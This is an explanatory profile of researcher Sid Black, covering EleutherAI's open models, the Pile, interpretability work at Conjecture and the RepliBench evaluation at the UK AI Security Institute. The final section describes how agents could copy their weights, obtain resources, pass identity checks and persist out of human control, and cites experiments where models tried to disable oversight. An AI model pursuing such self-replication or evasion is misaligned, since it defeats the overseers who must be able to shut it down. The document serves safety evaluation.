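# Sid Black: career and published work, from EleutherAI and Conjecture to the UK AI Security Institute

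## EleutherAI, Aleph Alpha and the open language models, 2020 to 2022

Sid Black is a machine learning researcher at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where he builds tests of what AI systems can do on their own. In July 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, and later led the development of its largest language model, GPT-NeoX-20B. He also wrote a paper on image understanding with researchers at the German company Aleph Alpha, and then co-founded the London startup Conjecture, which introduced itself in *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*. His profile on the site of MATS, an AI safety training programme, (*Sid Black*) lists him as a research scientist at the institute, but the institute's own staff page (also titled *Sid Black*) lists him as a research engineer.

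A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token in a text, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. During training, a program compares the network's predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, to make that token slightly more likely. After many billions of these adjustments, the network can also write text by producing one token at a time and adding each to the input for the next. Anyone who has the weights can run, study and alter the model, while someone who uses it only through a company's online service can do little more than send text and get text back.

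By 2020 researchers had found that a language model's performance improves predictably as the number of parameters grows. OpenAI announced GPT-3 that year, with 175 billion parameters, but released neither its weights nor its training data.

### The Discord server, the Pile and GPT-Neo

According to EleutherAI's own history, Connor Leahy, Black and Leo Gao started the group by opening a server on the chat platform Discord, where volunteers could work together on an open equivalent of GPT-3. The server was first called LibreAI. In a joking first-anniversary post, EleutherAI (2021) recalled that nobody expected to get very far, but that it was the height of a pandemic and they had little else to do. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, describe a group with no formal membership, whose early participants were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields.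 They acknowledge that because nobody drew a salary, people lost interest or delivered late.

Leahy had access to a large number of TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, through a Google research programme. Using them at this scale meant writing the training code in Mesh TensorFlow, an obscure library. Black did much of the difficult early work with it, and the anniversary post quotes one of his messages from the time, "AGH I HATE THIS LIBRARY".

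EleutherAI also assembled a training dataset, the Pile, and published it on 1 January 2021. It contained about 825 GiB of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, chat logs and program code. According to *The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021), Gao led the project, while Black implemented the code for training and evaluating models and processed three of the sources: YouTube subtitles, the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and the code-hosting site GitHub.

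The team used that training code to test whether a varied collection beats ordinary web text. They trained identical models of 1.3 billion parameters on 40 GB samples of the Pile, a filtered web crawl and a raw web crawl. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, the Pile model scored almost the same as the filtered-crawl model (50.1% against 49.7%). Training on the Pile helped clearly on encyclopedia text, and most of all on academic writing and code. Some of that gain is expected, since web crawls contain little academic writing or code.

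GPT-Neo, the first model family to come out of this work, was released on 21 March 2021, when Black announced on the server that anyone could download two models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. The group had kept them on hard drives for months because it considered them practice for something far bigger. The release lists Black first among five authors, ahead of Gao, Phil Wang, Leahy and Stella Biderman. The larger model had about one sixty-fifth of GPT-3's parameters. Even so, looking back on its own work in *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI calls it the most powerful open model of GPT-3's type at the time, and the first large language model whose makers had also published its training data. There was one larger open model, an 11-billion-parameter version of Megatron-LM, but Phang and colleagues report that it did worse than much smaller ones.

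### How GPT-NeoX-20B works

In January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave offered EleutherAI free use of GPUs, the graphics processors used for most AI training, to train a model on the scale of GPT-3. In return it asked the group to thank it, produce a compressed version that would be cheaper to run, and publish the weights. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the hardware for most of the year. Meanwhile, two other members, Ben Wang and Aran Komatsuzaki, used the spare TPUs to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that Black did not co-author.

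*GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes the model eventually trained on the CoreWeave machines. The paper has seventeen authors, and its appendix shows fairly precisely what Black did.

| Part of the work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Lead developer and overall point person | Black |
| Lead scientist and project manager | Biderman |
| Training infrastructure | Black, Biderman, Hallahan, Anthony, Weinbach |
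| Scaling experiments and optimisation | Black, Biderman, Anthony, Weinbach |
| Position embeddings: code | Black, Hallahan, Pieler |
| Position embeddings: experiments | Biderman, Golding, Pieler |
| Tokenizer: code | Black |
| Tokenizer: experiments | Biderman, Phang, Gao |
| Evaluations | Biderman, Gao, Tow, Black, Purohit, He, Golding |
| Implications for AI alignment | Gao, Leahy, Reynolds, McDonell |
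| Environmental impact | Biderman, Hallahan |

Like GPT-3, the model is a transformer: a stack of layers through which each token travels as a long list of numbers, a vector. Every layer has two blocks. The attention block lets a token's vector take in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately. If the vectors have width d, attention needs four square matrices, or 4d² parameters. The feed-forward block widens the vector to 4d and shrinks it again, which takes two matrices of 4d² each. One layer therefore holds 12d² parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B has 44 layers and a width of 6,144, so

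12 × 44 × 6,144² ≈ 19.9 billion.

The paper gives exactly this figure for the model's parameters outside its token tables. One table turns tokens into vectors, and the other turns vectors back into token probabilities. Each adds roughly 0.3 billion parameters.

The design departs from GPT-3 in a few places. One concerns word order, which attention on its own ignores. GPT-3 deals with this by adding a learned vector for each position in the text. GPT-NeoX-20B uses rotary position embeddings, a technique from 2021. Attention scores how relevant one token is to another by multiplying a "query" vector from the first with a "key" vector from the second. The rotary method splits both vectors into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between tokens at positions m and n then becomes

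x_mᵀ W_qᵀ R_(n−m) W_k x_n,

where x_m and x_n are the token vectors, W_q and W_k the query and key weights, and R the rotation. Only the difference n − m appears in it. Two words five places apart stand in the same positional relation wherever they occur in the text. The team rotated just the first quarter of the dimensions, which in early experiments gave the best trade between quality and speed.

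GPT-3 also runs the two blocks in each layer in sequence. For speed, GPT-NeoX-20B instead feeds both the same input and adds the results. When several GPUs share a layer, they have to stop and pool their partial results twice on each pass through it if the blocks run in sequence, but only once if they run in parallel. The parallel arrangement had raised throughput by 15% in Wang's earlier code.

It was here that the team made a mistake. Before a vector enters a block, a step known as layer normalisation rescales it. The plan was for both blocks to share one such step:

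x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₁(x)).

The code gave the attention and feed-forward layers separate layer norms, so the last term became FF(LN₂(x)). By the time anyone noticed, training had gone too far to restart. The authors disclosed the error and reported that it made no difference to performance in small-scale tests.

Black built the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Its nominal vocabulary is the same size as GPT-2's, 50,257 tokens, but the team derived the vocabulary afresh from the Pile and added single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces, so indented program code takes up far fewer tokens. This fits the group's hope that the model would be good at programming, which they didn't test for the paper because they had underestimated the cost of running the existing coding benchmarks. Black and colleagues mention evidence that the question-and-answer layout of the Pile's Stack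 Exchange portion, one of the sources Black had processed, strongly influences how models trained on it write code. He still pins the conversion tool on his GitHub profile, next to the GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX code.

### The training run

Training ran on twelve servers with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs each, 96 in all. The model was too large for any single GPU, so the team spread each copy across the eight GPUs of one server and trained twelve copies in parallel on different text, combining their corrections after every step. This kept the heaviest data traffic between GPUs inside each server. According to EleutherAI's second retrospective, the team wanted to keep snapshots of the model throughout training but had not set aside enough disk space, so someone had to move files by hand. They forgot more than once, and the run crashed.

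Sources disagree on how much text the model processed. The paper gives 150,000 steps of about 3.15 million tokens each, or about 472 billion in total, while the retrospective gives 400 billion. The higher figure looks better supported because the published configuration file lists the same step count. The lower one may be a rounded recollection.

GPT-NeoX-20B's training run went well past the end of the Pile, which is about 300 billion tokens long. The team had planned to stop after one pass, as was common practice, but the error on held-out text was still falling, so they started a second. A few months later, DeepMind's "Chinchilla" paper argued that most large models had been trained on too little text for their size, and that they needed about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on 20 to 24, which the retrospective attributes to chance. The retrospective reports no harm from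 repeating data, but calls the number of other researchers who had found harm hard to dismiss.

### How good it was

The natural comparison was FairSeq 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta and until then the largest open English model of this kind. GPT-NeoX-20B did better on 22 of 32 evaluations, worse on four, and within the margin of error on six, though it was also about 50% larger.

Black and his co-authors put more emphasis on how much GPT-NeoX-20B improved from zero-shot evaluations, where the prompt contains no solved examples, to few-shot evaluations, where it contains some. Going from zero examples to five raised its average score by 0.060, compared with 0.018 for FairSeq 13B. GPT-J, which was also trained on the Pile, gained 0.053, so they suspected that this dataset was the cause, though they had no explanation. The paper's detailed tables show that the examples hardly helped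 on everyday language tasks. GPT-NeoX-20B went from 0.535 to 0.538 on HellaSwag, where the model picks the likeliest ending to a short passage, and dropped from 0.720 to 0.698 on LAMBADA. Most of the average gain must have come from the arithmetic and exam questions.

HellaSwag was also the model's weakest result. The model scored four standard deviations below FairSeq 13B, with or without examples in the prompt, and the authors said they largely could not explain the gap. They had first blamed the amount of non-prose in the Pile, but models trained on the Pile scored higher on LAMBADA, a rather similar task.

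GPT-NeoX-20B answered 68% of two-digit subtraction questions correctly, against 58% for the largest GPT-3, but trailed it on two-digit addition by 57% to 77%. Black and his co-authors warned against reading the higher subtraction score as evidence of better reasoning, since other researchers had shown that GPT-J's accuracy on a sum tracks how often that sum occurs in the Pile. The largest GPT-3, about nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, stayed ahead on most language tasks, so the project fell short of replicating GPT-3.

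A software bug had lowered the model's first published scores. Training left the weights split across several GPUs, and the code that merged them into one file slightly damaged the model. EleutherAI's announcement, based on the merged version, reported that the model trailed FairSeq 13B on LAMBADA and HellaSwag. EleutherAI later wrote that this was never true. That is right for LAMBADA, but the paper used the undamaged weights and still found a deficit on HellaSwag.

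The group also concluded that published test scores may not be comparable if they were calculated differently. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, researchers can score a model by the probability it gives to either the letter or the text of the right answer. The group found that switching from the letter to the text raised scores by about as much as going from a model with 6.7 billion parameters to one with 175 billion.

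### The dispute over releasing the weights

Black announced the model in early February 2022, and the weights went online on 9 February. No larger language model of its type was free to download at the time. By the end of the year it was tied with two others for sixth largest, and the largest open model was as large as GPT-3.

Black and colleagues call the release itself the paper's most important contribution. They argue that researchers outside a few companies need the weights to study large models properly, especially for interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings. They cite papers that earlier open models made possible. They also dismiss the idea that secrecy prevents misuse, because those who want models kept private do not propose to give them up themselves, and a government or large company is far more likely to do large-scale harm than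 a random individual. To the concern that the release would speed up AI development, they reply that the most aggressive developers already had stronger models and that it was already widely known that scaling works. They add that these arguments depend on the particular circumstances of the release, and that others should think carefully before doing the same.

It is hard to tell how much of this is Black's own view. He is the paper's first author, but the appendix credits the part on alignment to Gao, Leahy, Reynolds and McDonell.

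The team offered the snapshots it saved during training to anyone who wanted to study how a model develops, but months later EleutherAI had received no serious requests for them.

The main objection is that EleutherAI contributed to a race between AI developers. Anonymous critics from within AI safety argued in 2023 that the group had been pivotal in the creation of Stability AI, which recruited much of its first team from EleutherAI's Discord server and later raised $100 million. They also argued that EleutherAI's sponsors mostly wanted capable models. CoreWeave, for example, used EleutherAI's models to sell a text-generation service. The critics thought the group could at least have given vetted researchers access first. They criticised Leahy and the organisation without singling out Black, and acknowledged that the open models had enabled some valuable safety research. EleutherAI's own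 retrospective supports parts of their factual account. It confirms that Stability hired most of the members with experience in image generation, and reproduces the announcement in which Black sent readers to CoreWeave's service to try the model.

Leahy answered critics of open release while responding to a slightly different charge, that founding the more secretive Conjecture meant he had changed his mind. He wrote that EleutherAI had never held that everything should be public. He said it released certain models in certain situations for specific reasons, would not have released anything that pushed the frontier, and had delayed or withheld some discoveries because they seemed dangerous to spread. The record supports his claim about the frontier, since the paper ranks GPT-NeoX-20B only thirteenth in size among comparable models of the day. But the critics were mostly complaining about people,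 money and know-how, and releasing weights selectively does little to address those complaints.

### MAGMA and Aleph Alpha

Companies could build on open weights as easily as academics could, and Black worked on an early example. *MAGMA* (Eichenberg, Black and colleagues, 2021) turned GPT-J into a model that can answer questions about pictures. Constantin Eichenberg and Black are listed as equal first authors. The other authors are Samuel Weinbach of Aleph Alpha, who also worked on GPT-NeoX-20B's infrastructure, and two researchers at Heidelberg University.

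The method leaves the language model's own weights frozen. An image first passes through the visual half of CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions, which yields a 12 × 12 grid of vectors. A small trained layer converts these 144 vectors to the width GPT-J expects, and they go in ahead of the text as if they were words. The team also inserted adapters into GPT-J's layers, small modules that squeeze a vector h through a narrow bottleneck and add the result back:

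A(h) = h + λ W_up φ(W_down h).

Here W_down shrinks the vector (by a factor of eight in the final model), φ is a simple nonlinear function, W_up restores the width, and λ sets the adapter's strength. Training adjusts the adapters, the conversion layer and the image network solely to predict the caption's next token. Removing the adapters restores the original GPT-J.

On OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge as well as the picture, the model reached 49.2% after further training on the task, just above the previous best of 48.0%. It did not lead on other benchmarks. On the more general VQA, for instance, it scored 68.0% against 75.5% for Google's SimVLM. The result was attractive because the model needed little training data. The team drew on a collection of about 25 million image-text pairs and trained on 7.6 million samples, around 0.2% of the roughly 4 billion that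 SimVLM had used.

In the paper's own comparisons, changing the training data improved results far more than adding the adapters named in its title. Adding adapters raised the average score across four question-answering benchmarks from 20.4 to 22.6 at best, and some versions brought no gain. With the same design and number of training steps, switching from a noisy web collection to the curated one raised the OKVQA score from 13.9 to 37.6, before any further training on the task. The curated collection included the benchmarks' training questions, as Eichenberg and colleagues acknowledge, but not their test questions.

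The paper's title page lists Black under Aleph Alpha without a job title, and gives a personal email address for him but company addresses for Eichenberg and Weinbach. This places him among Aleph Alpha's researchers in late 2021, while GPT-NeoX-20B was training, but does not show whether he was an employee, a contractor or a collaborator.

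## Conjecture and research on the insides of neural networks

By the time GPT-NeoX-20B came out, Black had already founded Conjecture in London with Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who had run a firm that developed core software for the Tezos cryptocurrency. The company works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

Conjecture's starting date depends on which event one counts. The long, anonymous assessment of Conjecture from 2023, which also criticized EleutherAI, puts the founding in late 2021, when the company had four employees, and the start of its first research agenda in March 2022. A company post from February 2024 dates the start to two years earlier, when the group moved into a small coworking space in London. Conjecture announced itself publicly on 8 April 2022 in *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*.

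The founders made Conjecture a for-profit company with products because they thought this would let them raise money quickly while leaving researchers free. Their backers included Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Patrick and John Collison, Andrej Karpathy, Arthur Breitman and Sam Bankman-Fried, and the founders kept complete control. The critics put the money raised in 2022 at about $10 million. Part of the first agenda was conceptual and included the idea that models like GPT simulate many different text-producing processes and are not agents with goals of their own. Black's published work belongs to another part, on interpretability methods that could scale to models with many billions of parameters.

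Conjecture kept its research private by default and checked whether findings would be dangerous to spread before publishing them. According to the critics, staff might not know that some projects existed, and only Leahy could see all of them. The public record of Black's work there is therefore incomplete, and outsiders can't tell how much is missing.

The announcement names Black as a founder but gives him no title, so his exact job is also uncertain. Leahy wrote in a comment that he and Black still helped EleutherAI with moderation, organisation and choosing projects, but had less time for it. He added that releasing larger models was no longer their priority and that Black had "much less time" for that work. It is unclear when Black left Conjecture. The 2023 critique names several researchers who had left by then, but not Black.

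### The problem the polytope lens began from

Black's main publication from this period is *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022), which Conjecture released as a post in September 2022 and as a paper in November. It has eleven authors, with Black and Lee Sharkey as equal first authors.

The obvious way to explain a network from the inside is to study single neurons, the small units whose outputs, called activations, make up the network's internal state. Researchers find the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Often the inputs share nothing obvious, and researchers call such neurons polysemantic. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT-2 Medium, responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired",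 and some prepositions.

The usual solution is to study directions, each a particular mix of activations across many neurons. On this view, the direction of an activation vector indicates which concept is present, and its length indicates how strongly. But a network may have to represent more concepts than it has neurons. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so they overlap and interfere with each other, an arrangement known as superposition.

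Black and colleagues noted a further difficulty, which is that a vector's length can also change its meaning. When they scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photo of a cougar without changing their direction, the network's classification changed to cheetah.

This can happen because networks apply a nonlinear function between layers. A common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Two ReLU units are enough to show the effect:

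y = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1).

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x < 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
| 0 < x < 1 | on | off | x | 1 |
| x > 1 | on | on | 2 − x | −1 |

Doubling the input from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the output, but doubling it again to 1.6 brings the output back to 0.4. The network is linear within each interval, but the rule changes whenever a unit switches on or off.

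The same thing happens in a large network with many inputs. Each neuron in the first layer divides the space of inputs with a flat boundary, which separates the inputs that turn it on from those that don't. Neurons in later layers add boundaries that bend where they cross earlier ones. Together, these boundaries cut the space into an enormous number of flat-sided regions, called polytopes, and within each region the whole network reduces to one linear map plus a constant. Each region's label is a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. In the example above, the labels are 00, 10 and 11.

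Neighbouring regions differ by one digit, so in a large network they usually transform their inputs in nearly the same way. (In the example, one switch reverses the slope, but that switch is half of the network.) The team proposed that a concept corresponds to a group of nearby polytopes. Earlier researchers had worked out the geometry, and one group had clustered such labels in a small network in 2014. Black and his co-authors added an attempt to use the geometry to interpret larger vision and language models.

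### What the experiments found

The team first tested whether small regions of activation space have a single meaning. They ran a clustering algorithm on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, and judged most of the clusters to be about one thing, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the on/off labels also worked, even though these leave out the activations' exact sizes. One cluster grouped "http" with "https", and another collected terms for groups of patients in medical trials. The text for GPT-2 came from the test portion of the Pile, the dataset Black had helped to build.

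This is fairly weak evidence for polytopes. If a network maps similar inputs to nearby points, clusters will look coherent under almost any theory, and Black and colleagues note that this is why nearest-neighbour search works. A reader made a similar point in the comments. The reader wrote that it would be more surprising if the values along a single polysemantic direction split into separate meaningful clusters, and asked whether the team had tried that.

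In a second analysis, the team extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small and compared them with the clusters. Most of the directions had one meaning across all the polytopes they passed through. This result favoured directions and was evidence against a strong version of the polytope view.

The next experiment tested whether boundaries separate concepts, in which case there should be more of them between pictures of different things. The team counted how many neurons switched on or off between two images' activations in InceptionV1, then divided by the distance between the activations, since images of different classes also lie further apart. Boundaries were denser between classes than within them, and the difference was small but too consistent to be chance (t = −14.7, p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). It grew towards the output, where the network represents whole objects rather than edges and curves.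 An untrained network did not show the same pattern, so training does put boundaries in meaningful places, though only slightly more often than elsewhere.

In the last experiment, which returned to scaling, the team expected InceptionV1 to change its answer where a growing activation vector crossed a dense band of boundaries. They found a dense band about halfway between the original vector and zero, so activations reached it when scaled down. When they scaled activations up, the boundaries became sparser and the answer still changed. They called the prediction partially supported, because the band might mark the lower limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning. That conclusion is generous, because the original puzzle was about scaling up.

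They acknowledged a drawback of the approach. Directions can be added together, so a description of a network can be built from parts, but nobody knew how to do that with polytopes. They wrote that they were "not sure" whether the gains were worth this drawback.

### The objection from layer normalisation

The same reader raised a more basic problem. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step involved in GPT-NeoX-20B's coding mistake, doesn't change a vector's direction but could move the vector into a different polytope. The reader therefore expected training to favour networks that store meaning in directions.

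The authors replied that this seemed reasonable and that they hadn't thought much about layer normalisation. They added that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful polytopes. For example, if all the boundaries pass through zero, the polytopes extend outwards forever and amount to directions. Since every layer is still nonlinear, an explanation would probably have to account for that somewhere.

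The reader answered that the directions view never required networks to be linear. Nonlinear steps can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and the researcher's task is to explain how. Any ReLU network has polytopes, even one with random weights, so their existence doesn't make them a useful unit of explanation. This seems right, so the polytope lens still needs a case where it explains something that directions can't. The cougar experiment comes closest, but the density measurements didn't account for its result.

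### Reading a transformer's weights as words

Later in 2022 Black put his name to work that assumed the opposite. Beren Millidge, who was also an author of the polytope paper, and Black looked for directions in the weights of GPT-2, using a standard tool called the singular value decomposition. It rewrites any matrix M as a sum of simple pieces:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces. Each piece measures how far an input points along one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount along another, u. The number σ gives the piece's strength, and the strongest pieces come first. Millidge and Black applied this to the feed-forward weights and to the matrix that determines what an attention head writes from the tokens it attends to. They then passed the resulting directions through the matrix the model uses to turn vectors into token probabilities,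 and read off the top tokens.

The lists were often coherent. One attention head in layer 22 of GPT-2 Medium had directions for writing, recordings, newspapers and social media. Another had a direction with fire at one end and ice at the other. Random matrices produced only gibberish. Millidge and Black estimated that in the model's later layers, 70–80% of the 50 strongest directions were highly interpretable.

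To check this more systematically, they labelled 960 feed-forward directions by hand, which took about six hours, and counted a direction as interpretable if roughly 70–80% of its tokens fitted a theme. The share of interpretable directions was higher in deeper layers. They also had GPT-3 propose themes for the directions in three sizes of GPT-2, and used a second prompt to catch themes it had made up. With this method, the share rose from about 40–50% in early layers to 80–90% in late ones. But the two methods disagreed about how interpretability varied with a direction's strength. In the hand labels, the strongest direction usually had little meaning and the weaker ones became harder to interpret, whereas GPT-3's labels gave roughly the same share at every strength. They called this a major inconsistency, and had no correct answers to check either method against.

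The decomposition also made it possible to edit the model by subtracting one piece from the matrix. Removing the "fire" piece reduced the model's likelihood of completing a suitable sentence with "fire" much more than removing other pieces did. Removing "ice" made "fire" more likely. A single edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, however, because many layers had similar functions. The method also failed on the weights that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, and it could not detect anything the network represents nonlinearly.

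Millidge and Black took their results as fairly strong support for the view that networks represent features as directions, at least in transformers. When a reader asked how this fitted with the polytope lens, the reply was that it didn't really, and that the team was trying several perspectives without being committed to any. Another reply calls the technique "mostly Beren's work" and is evidently Black's, since it refers to Millidge in the third person.

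### The critique of Conjecture's research

The anonymous critics judged nearly all of this work harshly. They thought Conjecture's public research, even taken together, fell short of the standard for a workshop paper, which is lower than the standard for a full conference paper. They complained of isolated observations that nobody followed up, unclear hypotheses and evidence that looked cherry-picked. The polytope post was one of their three main examples. They attributed the problems partly to the leaders' limited research experience, and noted that Black and Leahy had gained their experience of running an organisation mainly at EleutherAI.

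Conjecture called the document a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. But it largely agreed that its research output had been weak, and it had already said so in public. By then it had moved to building systems that imitate human reasoning in limited steps, and many of its interpretability researchers, including Sharkey, had left.

One commenter who knew the founders from early EleutherAI shared some of the critics' frustrations but thought a few posts, including the polytope lens, had the quality and novelty they had expected. The commenter considered Leahy a friend and so wasn't neutral, but the paper gives the opinion some support. Black and colleagues reported a prediction that mostly failed and an analysis that favoured the rival view, and they chose which image clusters to display at random from those with enough images. The charge of cherry-picking therefore doesn't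 fit the paper well, though the complaint about thin evidence does, since much of the work rested on the researchers' own reading of clusters.

Another commenter objected to the critics' standard itself, arguing that Conjecture had deliberately published early results, labelled as preliminary, while it looked for something promising. The critics replied that $10 million and some twenty staff were a lot to support on speculation alone.

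### Where the ideas stand in late 2026

The approach in the weights study has proved easier to build on. In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) apply the same decomposition to attention heads in CLIP, the image model whose visual half Black had used in MAGMA. They argue that listing the nearest words gives an incomplete reading, because a direction for "a red apple" might come out as just "red" or "apple". Their algorithm instead describes each direction as a weighted mix of a few related concepts, such as late December, winter clothing and bare trees. They can also strengthen or weaken individual directions to make CLIP rely less on misleading cues, without retraining it. This goes well beyond the single-word effects in GPT-2.

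The polytope lens faces a different challenge, because researchers now dispute the problem it was meant to solve. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable after all. He had previously helped to establish the opposite view. Cammarata went back to InceptionV1, where Black's team had found its dog-nose neuron, and attributed the confusing neurons in the model's late layers to flaws in the architecture. With later improvements to the design but the same size and training data, he found 99–100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret.

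Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Much of what looked like a random mixture was a concept that had spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for two very different inputs, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

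These findings weaken the case for abandoning neurons as a unit of analysis, but they don't settle whether a concept keeps its meaning at every strength. Cammarata's colleagues found that strength matters. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons have most of their influence when they fire unusually strongly, and are also easiest to describe then. In one Qwen model, switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. They still found some genuinely polysemantic neurons.

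Understanding each neuron also doesn't amount to understanding the network. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token if the error may rise by no more than the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest 286,000. Other researchers doubted the larger claim from the start. According to a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the best models' inner workings at under 0.01%. That figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, since knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't explain how hundreds of thousands of them produce an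 answer.

Some researchers in the field no longer make fully explaining neural networks their main aim. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes how Anthropic's team has shifted from breaking whole networks down into their parts towards detecting and explaining misbehaviour in current models. Black's later work on model internals at the UK AI Security Institute has a similarly practical purpose.

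## Testing whether AI agents could replicate themselves

At the UK AI Security Institute, Black moved from studying how models work internally to studying what they can do when people let them act. The British government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test the most advanced models for risks to national security and public safety. They had studied more than 30 models by December 2025, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

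It isn't clear when Black joined. His MATS profile uses the name the institute had until February 2025, which suggests he was there before then. His paper on self-replicating AI came out that April and must have taken months to prepare, so he probably joined in 2024 or very early in 2025. He is listed as a research scientist on that profile and a research engineer on the institute's staff page, which may only reflect a change of role.

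The MATS profile also lists Black's research interests, one of the few public statements of his aims. He wants to measure the risks from AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line to carry out multi-step tasks. This includes working out which threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) matter and building tests that cover more of them. He is also interested in standards for testing agents, tests that predict later abilities, and resilience to AI risks that nobody has foreseen. The list ends with "white-box" evaluation, which examines a model's internal workings as well as its answers and connects with his interpretability research at Conjecture.

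### Splitting replication into four abilities

Autonomous replication means that an AI agent copies itself to new computers and keeps the copies running without human help. If an agent could do this, shutting down one copy would leave the others running. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined whether agents could gather resources, copy themselves and adapt to unfamiliar problems. But the early test suites contained only a few tasks, which makes progress hard to track, as the *RepliBench* page on the independent site TakeoverBench points out.

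Black, Cooper Stickland and eight co-authors set out to cover the subject more fully in *RepliBench* (April 2025). Cooper Stickland's website (*Asa Cooper Stickland*) lists the paper with an asterisk beside both his name and Black's, which usually marks equal first authors.

The team adapted fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering in which an engineer starts from an accident and works backward through what would have to happen for it to occur, until the remaining events are simple enough to examine. The team started from an AI system spreading across the internet and identified four abilities it would need. The agent would have to obtain its own model's weights to copy, and get money or computing power to run the copies. It would also have to install working copies of itself on new machines, then keep its access to those machines and stay out of human control for long periods.

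Testing the component tasks separately can show which models are close to replicating and what is holding them back, even when every model would fail a test of the whole process. The institute also had in mind using the tests for an inability-based safety case, an argument that a system is safe because it can't do the harmful thing, whatever it might be inclined to do. According to the AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* announcement, a model that can't do all of the component tasks probably can't replicate either.

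The announcement also explains why the team measured ability. It cites experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or copy their own weights out of human control to protect a goal, and concludes that lack of skill may do more than lack of motive to stop models from escaping. Researchers arranged the conditions of those experiments, so the results are better evidence that a motive can arise than that it often does.

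### How the tasks and the scoring work

RepliBench groups its tasks into 20 families, and each family tests one skill. In one, the agent has to open an account with a cloud computing provider. In another, it has to pass an identity check like those banks use, known as "know your customer" or KYC. In a third, it has to copy itself across a network, and the copy has to be able to do the same. Most families contain several variants of different difficulty. For example, the team made it harder to take a model's weights by adding stronger security.

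The correct count is 20 task families and 86 tasks, but the institute's pages give different numbers. A short early abstract by Black and colleagues gives 201 tasks. The fuller abstract, as printed on the same site, has "201 novel task families" containing 86 tasks, which is impossible. The last digit of 201 is almost certainly a misplaced footnote mark, because the same abstract reports results out of 20 families. The announcement gives 65 tasks in one sentence and 86 in a caption.

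All the tests ran in sealed-off computing environments, and the team replaced outside services such as payment processors with simulations where it could. The paper's headline measure is pass@10, which is the chance that a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. It can be much higher than the chance of success on a single attempt. If a model succeeds 7% of the time and its attempts are independent, then

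pass@10 = 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

A model can thus score above 50% on a task that it fails thirteen times out of fourteen. This scoring method suits a study of danger because an agent that can keep trying needs to succeed only once, but it overstates the threat when a failed attempt would alert someone.

### What the models managed in early 2025

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the five leading models. Its pass@10 score was above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 when the team counted only the hardest variants. Performance was uneven across the four abilities.

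| Ability | What models could do | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Use cloud providers' websites, choose suitable machines, handle cryptocurrency | Passing identity checks |
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights out past simple security | More realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computers | Write programs that spread themselves | Setting up sturdy copies of an agent from scratch |
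| Persisting | Some component tasks | Keeping reliable access over time |

Models did best on tasks with a clear interface, such as a website with forms to fill in. They had some success persuading simulated people to give them money, but every model failed the identity check, often because it produced a crude drawing instead of a convincing ID card. Black and his co-authors thought identity checks would keep agents out of the ordinary financial system unless a human helped. They also expected the checks to become easier to pass, because better image generators had come out since the test.

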